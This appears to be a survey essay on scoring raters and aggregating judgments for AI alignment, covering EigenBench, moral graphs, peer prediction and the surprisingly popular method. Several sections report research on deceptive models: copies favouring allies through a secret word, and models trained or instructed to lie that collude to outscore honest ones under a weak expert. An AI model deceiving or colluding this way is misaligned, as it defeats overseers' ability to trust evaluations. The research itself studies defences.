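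Chang and colleagues tested a deliberate version of this attack. They started with three ordinary personas of GPT 4.1 Mini, then added as many as five copies instructed to use the word "plebeian" in their answers and prefer answers that contained it. Hiding who wrote each answer does not stop the attack, because the judges can recognise their allies from the text. Biologists call a similar pattern the greenbeard effect, in which a gene produces a visible trait and also makes its carriers help others with that trait.

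The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The three original personas kept roughly the same scores, even when the copies were a majority, but the researchers had rescaled the scores to keep the average of those three fixed. The result therefore shows only that the attack didn't much change how the three ranked among themselves, not that they kept their influence.

The copies didn't always follow their instructions to favour one another. Chang and colleagues expect that copies given more forceful instructions would dominate the ranking once they became a majority. The test therefore shows the effect of a weak attack, and a developer who trained a model to favour its own style might do more damage. If every copy gave all its trust to the other copies, they would form the kind of endorsement ring that absorbs the entire score when there are no restarts.

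EigenBench normally has no restarts, but Chang and colleagues describe a version that restarts at human judges. The more often it restarts, the closer the scores come to those the humans would give. Chang and colleagues tried this version with six models and two people, but not against the secret word. By the earlier argument about rings, restarts at trustworthy people should limit what the copies gain, as long as those people don't prefer the copies' answers.

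### A graph of values

PageRank can also rank things that can't vote, such as values. In 2023, with funding from OpenAI, researchers at the Meaning Alignment Institute used it to decide which values should guide a chatbot. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports the trial, which involved 500 people chosen to match the US population in age, sex and political affiliation.

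Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and asks what to do, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one about the weapons used in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It then summarised their answers as a "values card", which they could correct. After merging cards that meant the same thing, the researchers had 85 values.

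GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another in a particular context. In one, a parent's focus shifts from discipline to a child's curiosity. Participants each read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the graph got a link from the first value to the second for that context. The finished graph, which the researchers call a moral graph, had 100 links. PageRank picked the winning values for each context.

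Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling an unusual job. An employer could ask everyone to recommend the best person they know, rather than vote for a candidate, and follow the recommendations from there. Chains of nominated raters use a similar idea, but here the links are between values.

Suppose participants judge value A wiser than each of five others, and value D wiser than A. A direct count gives A five endorsements and D one. With PageRank and an even 15% restart, A scores 5.25 times as much as a value that nobody endorses, and D scores 5.46 times as much. D therefore ranks first, although nobody has compared it with the other five values.

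That result is reasonable only if the judgments are transitive, meaning that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Majority judgments can form a cycle, as in the earlier example with 23 voters. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity. They think it holds for at least one step, because most participants accepted the values that others had placed directly above theirs, but they say longer paths need more research.

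The researchers found only one small cycle in the graph and ignored its links. This is weaker support for transitivity than it seems, because the 85 values form 3,570 pairs and the 100 links cover fewer than 3% of them. A graph with so few links would have few cycles even if people's judgments often conflicted. The links also rest on few judgments. If all 500 participants judged three stories each, they made 1,500 judgments, or at most 15 per link on average.

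One case suggests that PageRank can bring out relevant experience. The researchers identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22% of those conversations. As more people took part, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. PageRank had no information about who had relevant experience. But this is one value on one question, and there is no independent way to check that it was the wisest.

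### What participants thought

Without a ground truth, the researchers evaluated the graph mainly by surveying participants. About 89% felt the process represented them well. Participants also saw their value beside one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and a similar share thought its position was fair. About 75% gained respect for other participants. On every relevant question, the process got higher ratings than two online consultations in which 300 people each voted on short statements.

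These answers concern the process, not its effects. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the trial, notes that participants had not used a model trained on the graph. It predicts that satisfaction will fall once moral graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

The stories may also have influenced the result, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge this risk and suggest using real accounts from participants instead. According to the earlier report, they dropped only 2 of 71 possible links because people disagreed about the direction. This could mean that people largely agree on which values are wiser, or that GPT-4 writes convincing stories. A fairer test would show different people stories in both directions for every pair of values and compare how often they approved.

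The paper leaves training a model on the graph to later work. Klingefjord proposed training an open model on the graph and having paid workers evaluate it in *Wise AI*, a grant project on the funding site Manifund. The project's final report gives no results and directs readers to the institute's newsletter. *Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper on representing human values, still cites the original trial as the demonstration of the method.

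## Peer prediction: scoring raters without knowing the right answer

A peer-prediction formula set the payments that made neighbours in Amravati report more accurately on one another. Such formulas score each rater by comparing their answers with other raters' answers, so raters don't have to say whom they trust. The scores can determine pay and could also determine how much weight a rater gets.

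### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme, called output agreement, pays a rater whenever a second rater gives the same answer. It rewards raters for guessing the common answer, which may not be the one they believe. Suppose raters look for dangerous errors in a chatbot's medical advice, and a careful rater notices such an error only 40% of the time. A rater who finds one knows the advice is dangerous, but also knows the second rater will probably miss it. Calling the advice safe earns the payment 60% of the time, and calling it dangerous earns it at most 40% of the time. If both raters think this through, neither reports any errors.

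Output agreement is sound only if, whatever a rater observes, the other rater is more likely to have observed the same thing than anything else. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) call this a strong assumption in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Comparisons of two chatbot answers come closer to meeting it if the developer randomises the order of the answers, because neither "first" nor "second" is then the more common verdict. But a rater may still guess that most people will prefer the longer answer, and vote for it.

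### Scoring the forecast

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) removes the advantage of giving the common rating by treating each rater's report as a forecast of another rater's report and scoring that forecast. The paper's example is about products, but it works equally well for chatbot answers. In a chatbot version, half the answers are good and half are poor. Raters like a good answer 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time, so they like 65% of answers overall.

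A rater who dislikes an answer should still expect the next rater to like it with probability 54%. Under output agreement, that rater would do better to claim to like it. A rater who likes the answer should put the probability at 71%. The organiser does these calculations and turns each report into the matching forecast, 54% or 71%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second rater's actual report. For someone who dislikes the answer, the expected scores are

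$$\text{honest: } 0.54\ln 0.54+0.46\ln 0.46=-0.69$$

$$\text{dishonest: } 0.54\ln 0.71+0.46\ln 0.29=-0.75$$

Honest reports earn more because an expected logarithmic score is highest when the forecast matches what the forecaster believes. The organiser can add a constant to make payments positive, or scale up the scores to make careful work worthwhile, without changing which report is best.

The multiplier may have to be large. In this example, a rater who reads each answer and reports honestly averages −0.632, while one who likes everything without reading averages −0.656. If a rater values the effort of reading at 10 cents, the multiplier must be at least $4.15 per point. The payment for a favourable report would then vary by about $3.75, depending on what one other rater reported.

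The organiser also needs to know how often raters like good answers and how often they like poor ones, and raters must trust the resulting forecasts. Past ratings can provide these rates for a familiar task, but not for a new one.

Scoring raters in sequence causes another problem. If the organiser compares each rater with the next, the last rater has nobody to be compared with and no reason to be careful. The second-to-last rater is then scored against an unreliable report and loses the incentive too, as does every rater before that. Miller and colleagues solve this by scoring the last three raters in a ring. With ten raters, the organiser scores the eighth against the ninth, the ninth against the tenth and the tenth against the eighth, and keeps all three reports secret until everyone has answered.

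### Asking raters what others will say

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, avoids the need for past data by asking each person for their own answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum gives high scores to answers that turn out to be more common than people collectively predicted. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares. People also earn points for accurate predictions.

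Suppose 30% of raters call an answer harmful, but the average prediction was 20%. "Harmful" then scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, while "safe" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, although most people chose it. Raters can expect to score highest by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the answer harmful expects more people to agree than the rest of the group does, and so expects "harmful" to be more common than predicted. According to Prelec, this holds even for people who believe they are in the minority.

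The guarantee requires a very large number of people to answer the same question, and a company usually pays for only a few ratings of each answer. A later version works in small groups, but everyone can earn the maximum score in it by always giving the same answer. (The predictions can also help to find the correct answer, which is how the surprisingly popular method uses them.)

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

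Raters usually judge many items, so an organiser can see how often each rater gives a particular answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use these frequencies to separate informative agreement from coincidence. A rater gets 1 point for agreeing with another rater on a shared item and 0 for disagreeing, minus the probability that the two would have agreed by chance.

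Suppose raters A and B both judge items 1 to 5. Each also judges five items that the other doesn't see. On these, A answers "safe" four times and B three times. If they answered at random with these frequencies, they would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

| Item | Rater A | Rater B | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Harmful | Harmful | 1 | 0.44 |
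| 3 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Safe | Harmful | 0 | −0.56 |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.44 |

A's average score is 0.24. If A had answered "safe" every time without reading, A would have agreed with B on three of the five shared items, a rate of 0.6. But chance agreement would also have been 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6, so A's average score would have been zero. If both raters always answered "safe", they would agree every time, but chance agreement would be 1, so they would also score zero.

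If the raters have competences $p$ and $q$ and err independently, and a share $\pi$ of the items are harmful, the expected score is

$$2(2p-1)(2q-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

(The paper's formula for equally competent raters leaves out the factor 2.) A rater's score therefore rises with competence, and someone who guesses scores zero on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that everyone working carefully and honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives raters a higher average score. They assume that every rater who makes an effort is at least as accurate as a coin toss.

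The score is least informative when one answer is rare. For two raters with competences of 0.8 and 0.7, the expected score is 0.12 if half the items are harmful, but only 0.023 if 5% are. Chance variation is then more likely to hide the difference between a careful rater and a careless one.

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) introduced the correlated agreement mechanism for questions with more than two answers. It counts two reports as agreeing if that pair appears on the same item more often than it would by chance, so "mild harm" and "serious harm" might count as agreement. The paper proves that the mechanism has "informed truthfulness", meaning that no equilibrium gives raters a higher score than honest reporting, and answering without effort gives them a strictly lower one.

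*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) examines how many shared items such scores need. It considers scores that never reward a rater for distorting their reports, whatever the pattern of the two raters' judgments. With three or fewer shared items, every such score is always zero on average. With four or five items and two possible answers, there is exactly one that isn't, apart from changes of scale, and with six or more items there are others.

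Yuqing Kong proposed that unique score, which is the square of a determinant. With two possible answers, the determinant is the product of the frequencies of the two kinds of agreement (both "safe" or both "harmful") minus the product of the frequencies of the two kinds of disagreement. It is zero for unrelated reports. Changing some reports at random multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so the score can't grow. But the score can be tiny, such as 0.0036 for raters with competences of 0.8 and 0.7 on evenly divided items, compared with 0.0625 for two perfect raters.

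### What an equilibrium promises

"Truth-telling is an equilibrium" means that a rater can't expect to earn more by being dishonest or lazy as long as everyone else is honest and careful. It doesn't mean that raters will be honest and careful, or that honest raters are right. There may also be other equilibria in which raters earn more.

In the example from Miller and colleagues, raters could all claim to like every answer without reading any of them. Each would then score ln 0.71 = −0.34, better than the honest average of −0.63, and nobody could gain by being the only honest rater. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) makes the same general point and describes another way such a scheme can fail. An AI research tool proposed a peer-prediction method for grading, but its internal reviewer rejected the method because it compared graders with a number unrelated to what they had seen, so honest grades could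 earn nothing extra.

Once chance agreement is subtracted, a rater who makes the same choice on every item scores zero, but raters can still coordinate on something that varies from item to item. If they all choose the longer of two answers, and the longer one comes first half the time, they always agree while chance agreement is 0.5, so each scores 0.5. Honest raters who are right 80% of the time score only 0.18, and they have to read the answers. Length is an obvious cue, so raters can settle on it without talking to one another.

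Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. For every scheme that uses only raters' reports and doesn't require the organiser to know in advance how honest judgments are distributed, there are situations in which honesty isn't the best equilibrium for everyone. If careful judgment takes effort and following the cue takes none, there are situations in which every rater earns more by following the cue. This is because the reports don't show whether a pattern comes from quality or length, so the pattern that pays more could be the one that comes from length.

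A small number of checks by people the organiser trusts can change this. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that even a slight chance of being paired with a trusted rater removes essentially all bad equilibria from their scheme, but they assume that raters can coordinate only on honest judgment. Gao and colleagues find that when raters can also coordinate on cues that take little effort to read, rewarding them only on the checked items requires no more checks than combining the checks with peer prediction. Checks alone only have to give each rater enough reason to be careful, whatever the others do, whereas peer prediction gives each rater a reason to keep doing what the group does.

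Experiments have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported honestly and one in which they coordinated on uninformative answers.

### Raters who copy a language model

Raters can now ask a chatbot, which gives them a much better cue than length. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts correlated agreement to this case. The developer asks a language model to label the same items and compares raters only within groups of items that have the same model label. Raters therefore score only for information that the model's label doesn't already contain. For example, if two raters copy the model exactly, they agree on every item it labelled "first answer better", but they agree just as often across different items in that group, so the subtraction leaves zero.

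They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some human raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common label. For each method, the table shows the average probability that a real rater scored higher than a cheat, and the level this probability stayed above in 90% of trials.

| Method | Average | Exceeded in 90% of trials |
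|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Correlated agreement, given GPT-4's labels | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Without the model's labels, a bad mix of cheats could make the scores worse than a coin toss. The improvement depends on the developer choosing the right model. In the tests, human raters agreed with one another more than with the copied labels, after allowing for the developer's labels, as long as the copied labels came from the same model as the developer's. The method can also fail against someone who judges an item and then mixes that judgment with the model's. When a model is more accurate than the raters, penalising people who copy it would preserve independent human opinions but reduce accuracy.

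### When a score decides a bonus or a job

Most guarantees concern a rater's average score, but few raters are paid in exact proportion to their scores. A company may instead give a bonus to the top quarter of raters or drop those who score below a cutoff. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues show that under such schemes honesty may not be the best strategy, even if everyone else is honest.

Suppose two raters are each right 80% of the time, "safe" and "harmful" are equally common, and both judge the same two items. Correlated agreement takes how often their reports match on the same item and subtracts how often one rater's report on one item matches the other's report on the other item. If both report honestly, each scores 1 with probability 23%, 0 with probability 72% and −1 with probability 5%. A rater who marks both items "safe" always scores 0. Honest work scores higher on average, but a rater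 who would lose the job for a negative score is safer marking both items "safe" without reading them.

Other schemes have the opposite weakness. One pays more for agreement on rarer answers, so if a bonus requires the highest possible score, a rater does best by always giving the rarest answer.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore propose a stronger standard, stochastically dominant truthfulness. It requires that an honest rater be at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach or exceed any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores, however the company turns scores into rewards. They find that none of the existing mechanisms they examine meets this standard without strong assumptions about raters' judgments.

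One remedy is to turn the score into a lottery. In the example, an honest rater's average score of 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1 becomes a 59% chance of a prize, compared with 50% for the rater who doesn't read. Because there are only two outcomes, a rater can do better only by raising the chance of winning. But the lottery also adds luck to the score. For output agreement over 100 items, the effect of effort relative to random variation falls to a tenth of what it was without the lottery. Running a separate lottery for each batch of items recovers part of the loss.

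Their own mechanism, enforced agreement, fixes in advance how many times each answer may appear. If the limit is five "safe" and five "harmful" and a rater reports eight "safe", the software changes three of those, chosen at random, to "harmful" and then pays for agreement with another rater. Exaggerating the common answer gains nothing, because the software reverses the excess. For two possible answers, they prove that this meets their standard if the raters' judgments are positively correlated. In simulations with 50 raters and 500 items, enforced agreement combined with a threshold bonus elicited a given level of effort at the lowest cost. The proof still assumes that the other rater is honest, so raters could still coordinate on a cue that takes little effort to check.

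Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, address the comparisons used in RLHF. In their model, which makes the same assumptions as reward modelling, raters choose both how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They define three properties a payment scheme should have, covering uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort, and propose a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" has all three.

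### Scoring language models with a weaker model

The mechanisms so far compare short answers, while language models often write pages of reasoning. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, extend peer prediction to free text. Several models, the participants, answer a question. Another model, the expert, estimates how probable one participant's answer is, with and without having read another's. The answer to be predicted is the target, and the other is the source. The source scores

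$$\log\Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{source})-\log\Pr(\text{target})$$

If reading the source raises the probability of the target from 5% to 20%, the source scores ln 4 = 1.39. If it lowers the probability from 5% to 1%, the source scores −1.61. Every participant takes a turn as source and as target, and its final score is its average score as a source.

The prompt presents the two participants as students called Alice and Bob. It shows the expert three earlier questions with both students' answers, followed by the new question and Alice's answer. The software then measures the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, including his reasoning, without asking the expert which answer is right.

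The paper's first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. Under this assumption, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. The expected score is the mutual information between the source and the target, which measures how much one reveals about the other, and distorting an answer can't increase it.

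The second theorem drops the shared beliefs. If the agents' beliefs come from the same population and don't differ without limit, honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group. The required number of participants, and of experts, is

$$16K\log\left(K+|\mathcal A|/\delta\right),\qquad\text{where } K=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon$$

$I_0$ limits how strongly two answers can be related, $L_0$ limits how much beliefs differ, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers. $\epsilon$ is the most anyone could gain by lying, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $I_0=L_0=1$, four possible answers, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of about a thousand characters, it requires more than a million. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the main experiments used a handful of participants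 and often a single expert, far too few for the guarantee to apply.

### Restoring a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to undo the damage without using any correct answers. Four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 135 million parameters. The researchers used its scores to make 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

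This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on a model judge's direct ratings of each answer, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four copies the expert worked with were honest. The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model, which suggests that the method removes deception more readily than it adds knowledge.

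In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues measured how well scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. Model judges that rated answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and still worked when participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert.

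They explain this by comparing the expert to a juror, the target to a defendant, and the source to an informant. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, so the informant's testimony makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on it. Suppose a strong expert gives the target's answer a probability of 60% unaided, 70% after reading an honest source and 55% after a deceptive one. The two sources' scores differ by ln(70/55) = 0.24. If a weak expert's probabilities are 10%, 40% and 5%, the scores differ by ln(40/5) = 2.08, so the deception is much easier to detect. (These probabilities are only an illustration.)

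To test whether the expert simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's, the researchers mixed different families of models, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The advantage still grew with the size gap. It also grew when ordinary RLHF had taught the deceptive model to mislead people, instead of the model following instructions to lie. But the pattern isn't regular. In pairs of honest and deceptive copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a 1.5-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy higher on 77% of questions, while a 3-billion-parameter expert did so on only 44%.

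Detecting lies is also different from identifying correct answers. Peer-prediction scores had a correlation with correctness of 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter judge had a higher correlation than either, at 0.24. Correlations with a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. When the results were averaged by subject, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore seems to work worst in some of the areas where developers have no program to check answers.

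### When most participants deceive

Both theorems apply when one participant deceives and the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues say the theorems don't cover collusion. In a group of four models with a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive model scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three of the four were deceptive, the deceptive models scored higher because their answers had become useful for predicting one another.

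The method resisted deception better with a much smaller expert of 360 million parameters. Honest participants still scored higher than deceptive ones when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models had similar instructions but hadn't agreed on a common story, so deliberate collusion might be harder to detect. Shared errors could have the same effect without any intent to deceive, and Hossain and colleagues found that the strongest model judges make many of the same errors.

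### From scores to weights

Peer-prediction scores could supply something that nominations lack, an estimate of competence based on what raters do. Suppose raters A, B and C are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, err independently, and judge items on which both answers are equally common. By Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, the expected scores are $s_{AB}=0.16$, $s_{AC}=0.08$ and $s_{BC}=0.04$. An organiser who knows only these scores can recover A's competence from

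$$(2p_A-1)^2=\frac{2\,s_{AB}\,s_{AC}}{s_{BC}}=0.64$$

which gives $p_A=0.9$, assuming that A is right more often than not. The other two follow in the same way, and the organiser can give everyone their log-odds weight. The pairwise scores could also fill a trust matrix, with each rater trusting the others in proportion to their scores. The trust scores would then be 43% for A, 36% for B and 21% for C, which is at least the right order.

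Now suppose B and C copy the same source, which is right 60% of the time. They agree on everything, so $s_{BC}$ rises to 0.5, while each scores 0.08 with A. The same calculation now puts B and C at 100% competence and A at 58%. In the trust matrix, B and C get 44% each and A gets 12%. B and C gain control much as an endorsement ring does, even though no rater has endorsed another. A developer using such scores therefore has to compare raters who are unlikely to share sources, or remove the shared cue as Zhang, Pang and colleagues do.

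If delegation sends ten votes to one final voter and the software records them as ten answers, those answers will agree perfectly and inflate everyone's scores. Only answers that raters worked out for themselves should count, so people who usually delegate would still have to judge some items. The organiser could then use the scores to suggest delegates or limit the delegates' weight.

A hierarchy could tie every rater's score to the judgment of a few trusted graders. Gao and colleagues describe a proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues for students who grade one another's work. Trusted graders check the students at the top of a tree, and each lower layer is scored against the one above. If students in one layer grade honestly, students in the layer below do best by grading honestly too. By the formula for chance-adjusted agreement, comparison with someone who is right 80% of the time keeps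 60% of the incentive that a perfect answer key would provide. This loss doesn't accumulate across layers as long as everyone stays careful. However, students must know which layer they are in, so the scheme treats them differently from the start.

One version of Qiu and colleagues' method gives experts different weights, and trust scores could also be used to set them. Ranking experts by general ability might be the wrong way to do this, since in their tests, groups of experts improved most when the smaller models had more weight.

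Using scores to set influence also changes what raters want. Peer prediction assumes that raters care only about their score and the effort it takes. But as with EigenTrust, a rater who wants to sway the results on one subject could gain influence by rating honestly and then use it on that subject.

### The rater who is right alone

A correct answer that nobody else gives counts as a disagreement, so it scores below zero when the organiser subtracts chance agreement. These penalties can leave the most accurate rater with the lowest score. Suppose ordinary raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of items, but only 10% of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. One nurse is right on every item. Ordinary raters agree with the nurse 66% of the time and with one another 71% of the time. If the two possible answers are equally common, the nurse scores 0.16 and the ordinary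 raters about 0.20. Weights based on these scores would give the nurse the least influence.

The nurse could raise this score by giving the popular wrong answer whenever the misconception applies. Honesty is the best strategy in the theory only because it assumes raters can't tell which items will mislead the others, but experts often can.

Qiu and colleagues note that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. If the nurse's written answer explains the misconception, it might earn a good score by helping an expert model predict the others' answers. Qiu and colleagues haven't tested a lone correct participant against a majority who honestly believe something false. The nurse could also score well under the Bayesian Truth Serum, where an answer scores well if 2% of people give it but the average prediction was that 1% would.

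## The surprisingly popular method

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the idea behind the Bayesian Truth Serum to find the correct answer to a question. Everyone answers the question and predicts how others will answer it. The method then picks the answer that got a larger share of the answers than people predicted on average, even if most people chose another one.

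The main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it as a large, historic city. A minority say no because they know the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, and people who say no expect to be outnumbered, so the average prediction for yes votes is higher than the actual number. This makes "no" the surprisingly popular answer.

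### Same votes, different truths

A group could instead give more weight to people who are more confident, but confidence doesn't always reveal who is right. Prelec and colleagues show this with a simple model of two questions: whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which it isn't, and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. On both questions, two-thirds of people say yes and are 67% sure, while one-third say no and are 83% sure. In the model, everyone knows how the votes would split if each answer were correct, but not which answer is correct.

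| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if "yes" is correct | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| Yes votes if "no" is correct | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Prediction by people who say yes | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Prediction by people who say no | 71.4% | 25.0% |
| Average prediction | 81.0% | 41.7% |
| Actual yes votes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Someone who says yes to Philadelphia gives a two-thirds chance to the first row and a one-third chance to the second, and so predicts 2/3 × 95.2 + 1/3 × 66.7 = 85.7% yes votes. An organiser who saw only votes and confidence could not tell the two questions apart. Prelec and colleagues prove that any pattern of votes and confidence is compatible with any answer being correct.

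### Why the correct answer beats its prediction

"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" proves that, for questions with two possible answers, people on average underestimate the share of votes for the correct one, unless everybody votes for it. The theorem assumes a very large group of people who reason correctly about probabilities, know how the votes would split if either answer were correct, and have independent evidence.

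The proof has two steps. First, an answer gets more votes when it is correct than when it is wrong, because evidence for it is then more common. In the Philadelphia model, "no" gets 33.3% of the votes if it is correct and 4.8% if it is wrong. Second, each person's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares, so nobody predicts more than 33.3%. Let $s$ be the correct answer's actual share, $s'$ the share it would get if it were wrong, and $q$ the average probability that people give to its being correct. The actual share then exceeds the average prediction by

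$$s-\big[qs+(1-q)s'\big]=(1-q)(s-s')$$

In the example, $q$ is one half, so the gap is 0.5 × 28.6 = 14.3 percentage points. A third of the group says no, and the average prediction is 19%.

In effect, the predictions set the share of votes each answer needs to win. In this model, "yes" would need more than 83.3% of the votes on Philadelphia, but only more than 33.3% on Columbia. Someone who knew the first two rows but had no evidence of their own would expect these shares on average.

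People don't have to calculate this exactly. If everyone assumed that their own answer was correct and predicted the matching split, "no" would still win. Some people may find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. In the Philadelphia model, the wrong answer would win if about 46% of people did this.

### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions. Students judged whether each state's largest city was its capital, online workers answered trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant. Art professionals and students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the method made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. On the questions where respondents also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

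The method reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on trivia. On 81% of the trivia questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which made the method nearly the same as a majority vote.

The choice of questions probably favoured the method. Asking about the largest city in every state produces many questions like the one about Philadelphia. For the trivia test, the researchers balanced questions that most people had got right in a pilot with ones that most had got wrong. A company's everyday rating tasks may contain far fewer questions that the majority gets wrong, which would leave the method fewer errors to correct.

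The art study shows how a majority can be wrong without holding any false belief about the market. Most artworks sell for less than $30,000, so a person unsure about a painting reasonably guesses that it is cheap. When many people do this, the vote counts this shared knowledge repeatedly. The average professional had a 30% chance of recognising a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%. Raters looking for rare dangerous errors in a chatbot's answers could have the same problem, because "safe" is usually a good guess.

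### Predicting games and elections

The results are much weaker for future events. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. The table shows how many forecasts were correct, with ties counting as half.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 116.5 | 111 |
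| 216 football games, students with top test scores | 127.5 | 130 |
| 110 US elections, all participants | 87 | 88 |
| 110 US elections, self-rated experts | 85 | 79 |
| 110 US elections, participants with top test scores | 87.5 | 91 |
| 465 basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 306.5 | 313 |

The method did slightly better than majority vote among people who had shown their knowledge on a test, and worse among people who considered themselves experts. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

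*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (2018) reported that the method beat every alternative. In a *Corrigendum*, Lee, Danileiko and Vi later fixed a coding error. The method had picked 170 of 256 winners rather than 174, slightly fewer than a majority vote of the same self-rated experts. In one game, 22% of them chose the Cleveland Browns and the average prediction of that share was 20%, so the method picked the Browns, who lost.

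That example suggests why forecasting is difficult for the method. Some people already know that the capital is Harrisburg, but nobody knows in advance who will win a game. If a team gets slightly more votes than people predicted, the difference may reflect random variation or the team's loyal fans. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the method selects the answer that best fits the available evidence, and there may be little evidence about a close game.

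### Several options and rankings

With three or more options, several may beat their predicted shares, so Prelec and colleagues use a different score. For each option $k$, let $f(k)$ be its share of the votes, and $g(i\mid k)$ the share that people who chose $k$ predict for option $i$. The score is

$$V(k)=f(k)\sum_i\frac{g(i\mid k)}{g(k\mid i)}$$

For Philadelphia, "no" scores 1/3 × (1 + 0.714/0.143) = 2, and "yes" scores 2/3 × (1 + 0.143/0.714) = 0.8. The scores are proportional to how likely each group thinks the correct answer is. People who say no give it a probability of 5/6, which is 2.5 times the 1/3 that people who say yes give it. The formula therefore identifies the people who would be least surprised by the truth. The method works if each option has its own type of evidence and the people who choose an option think it more likely than anyone else does. *Identifying Wisdom (of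 the Crowd)* (2021) notes that Prelec and McCoy later extended the approach to any number of answers and types of evidence.

Rankings are harder because four items can appear in 24 orders, and few people could predict the share of votes for each. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Shah and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares two items at a time and asks for simpler predictions, such as which order will be most common. It uses two fixed numbers to convert these predictions into percentages.

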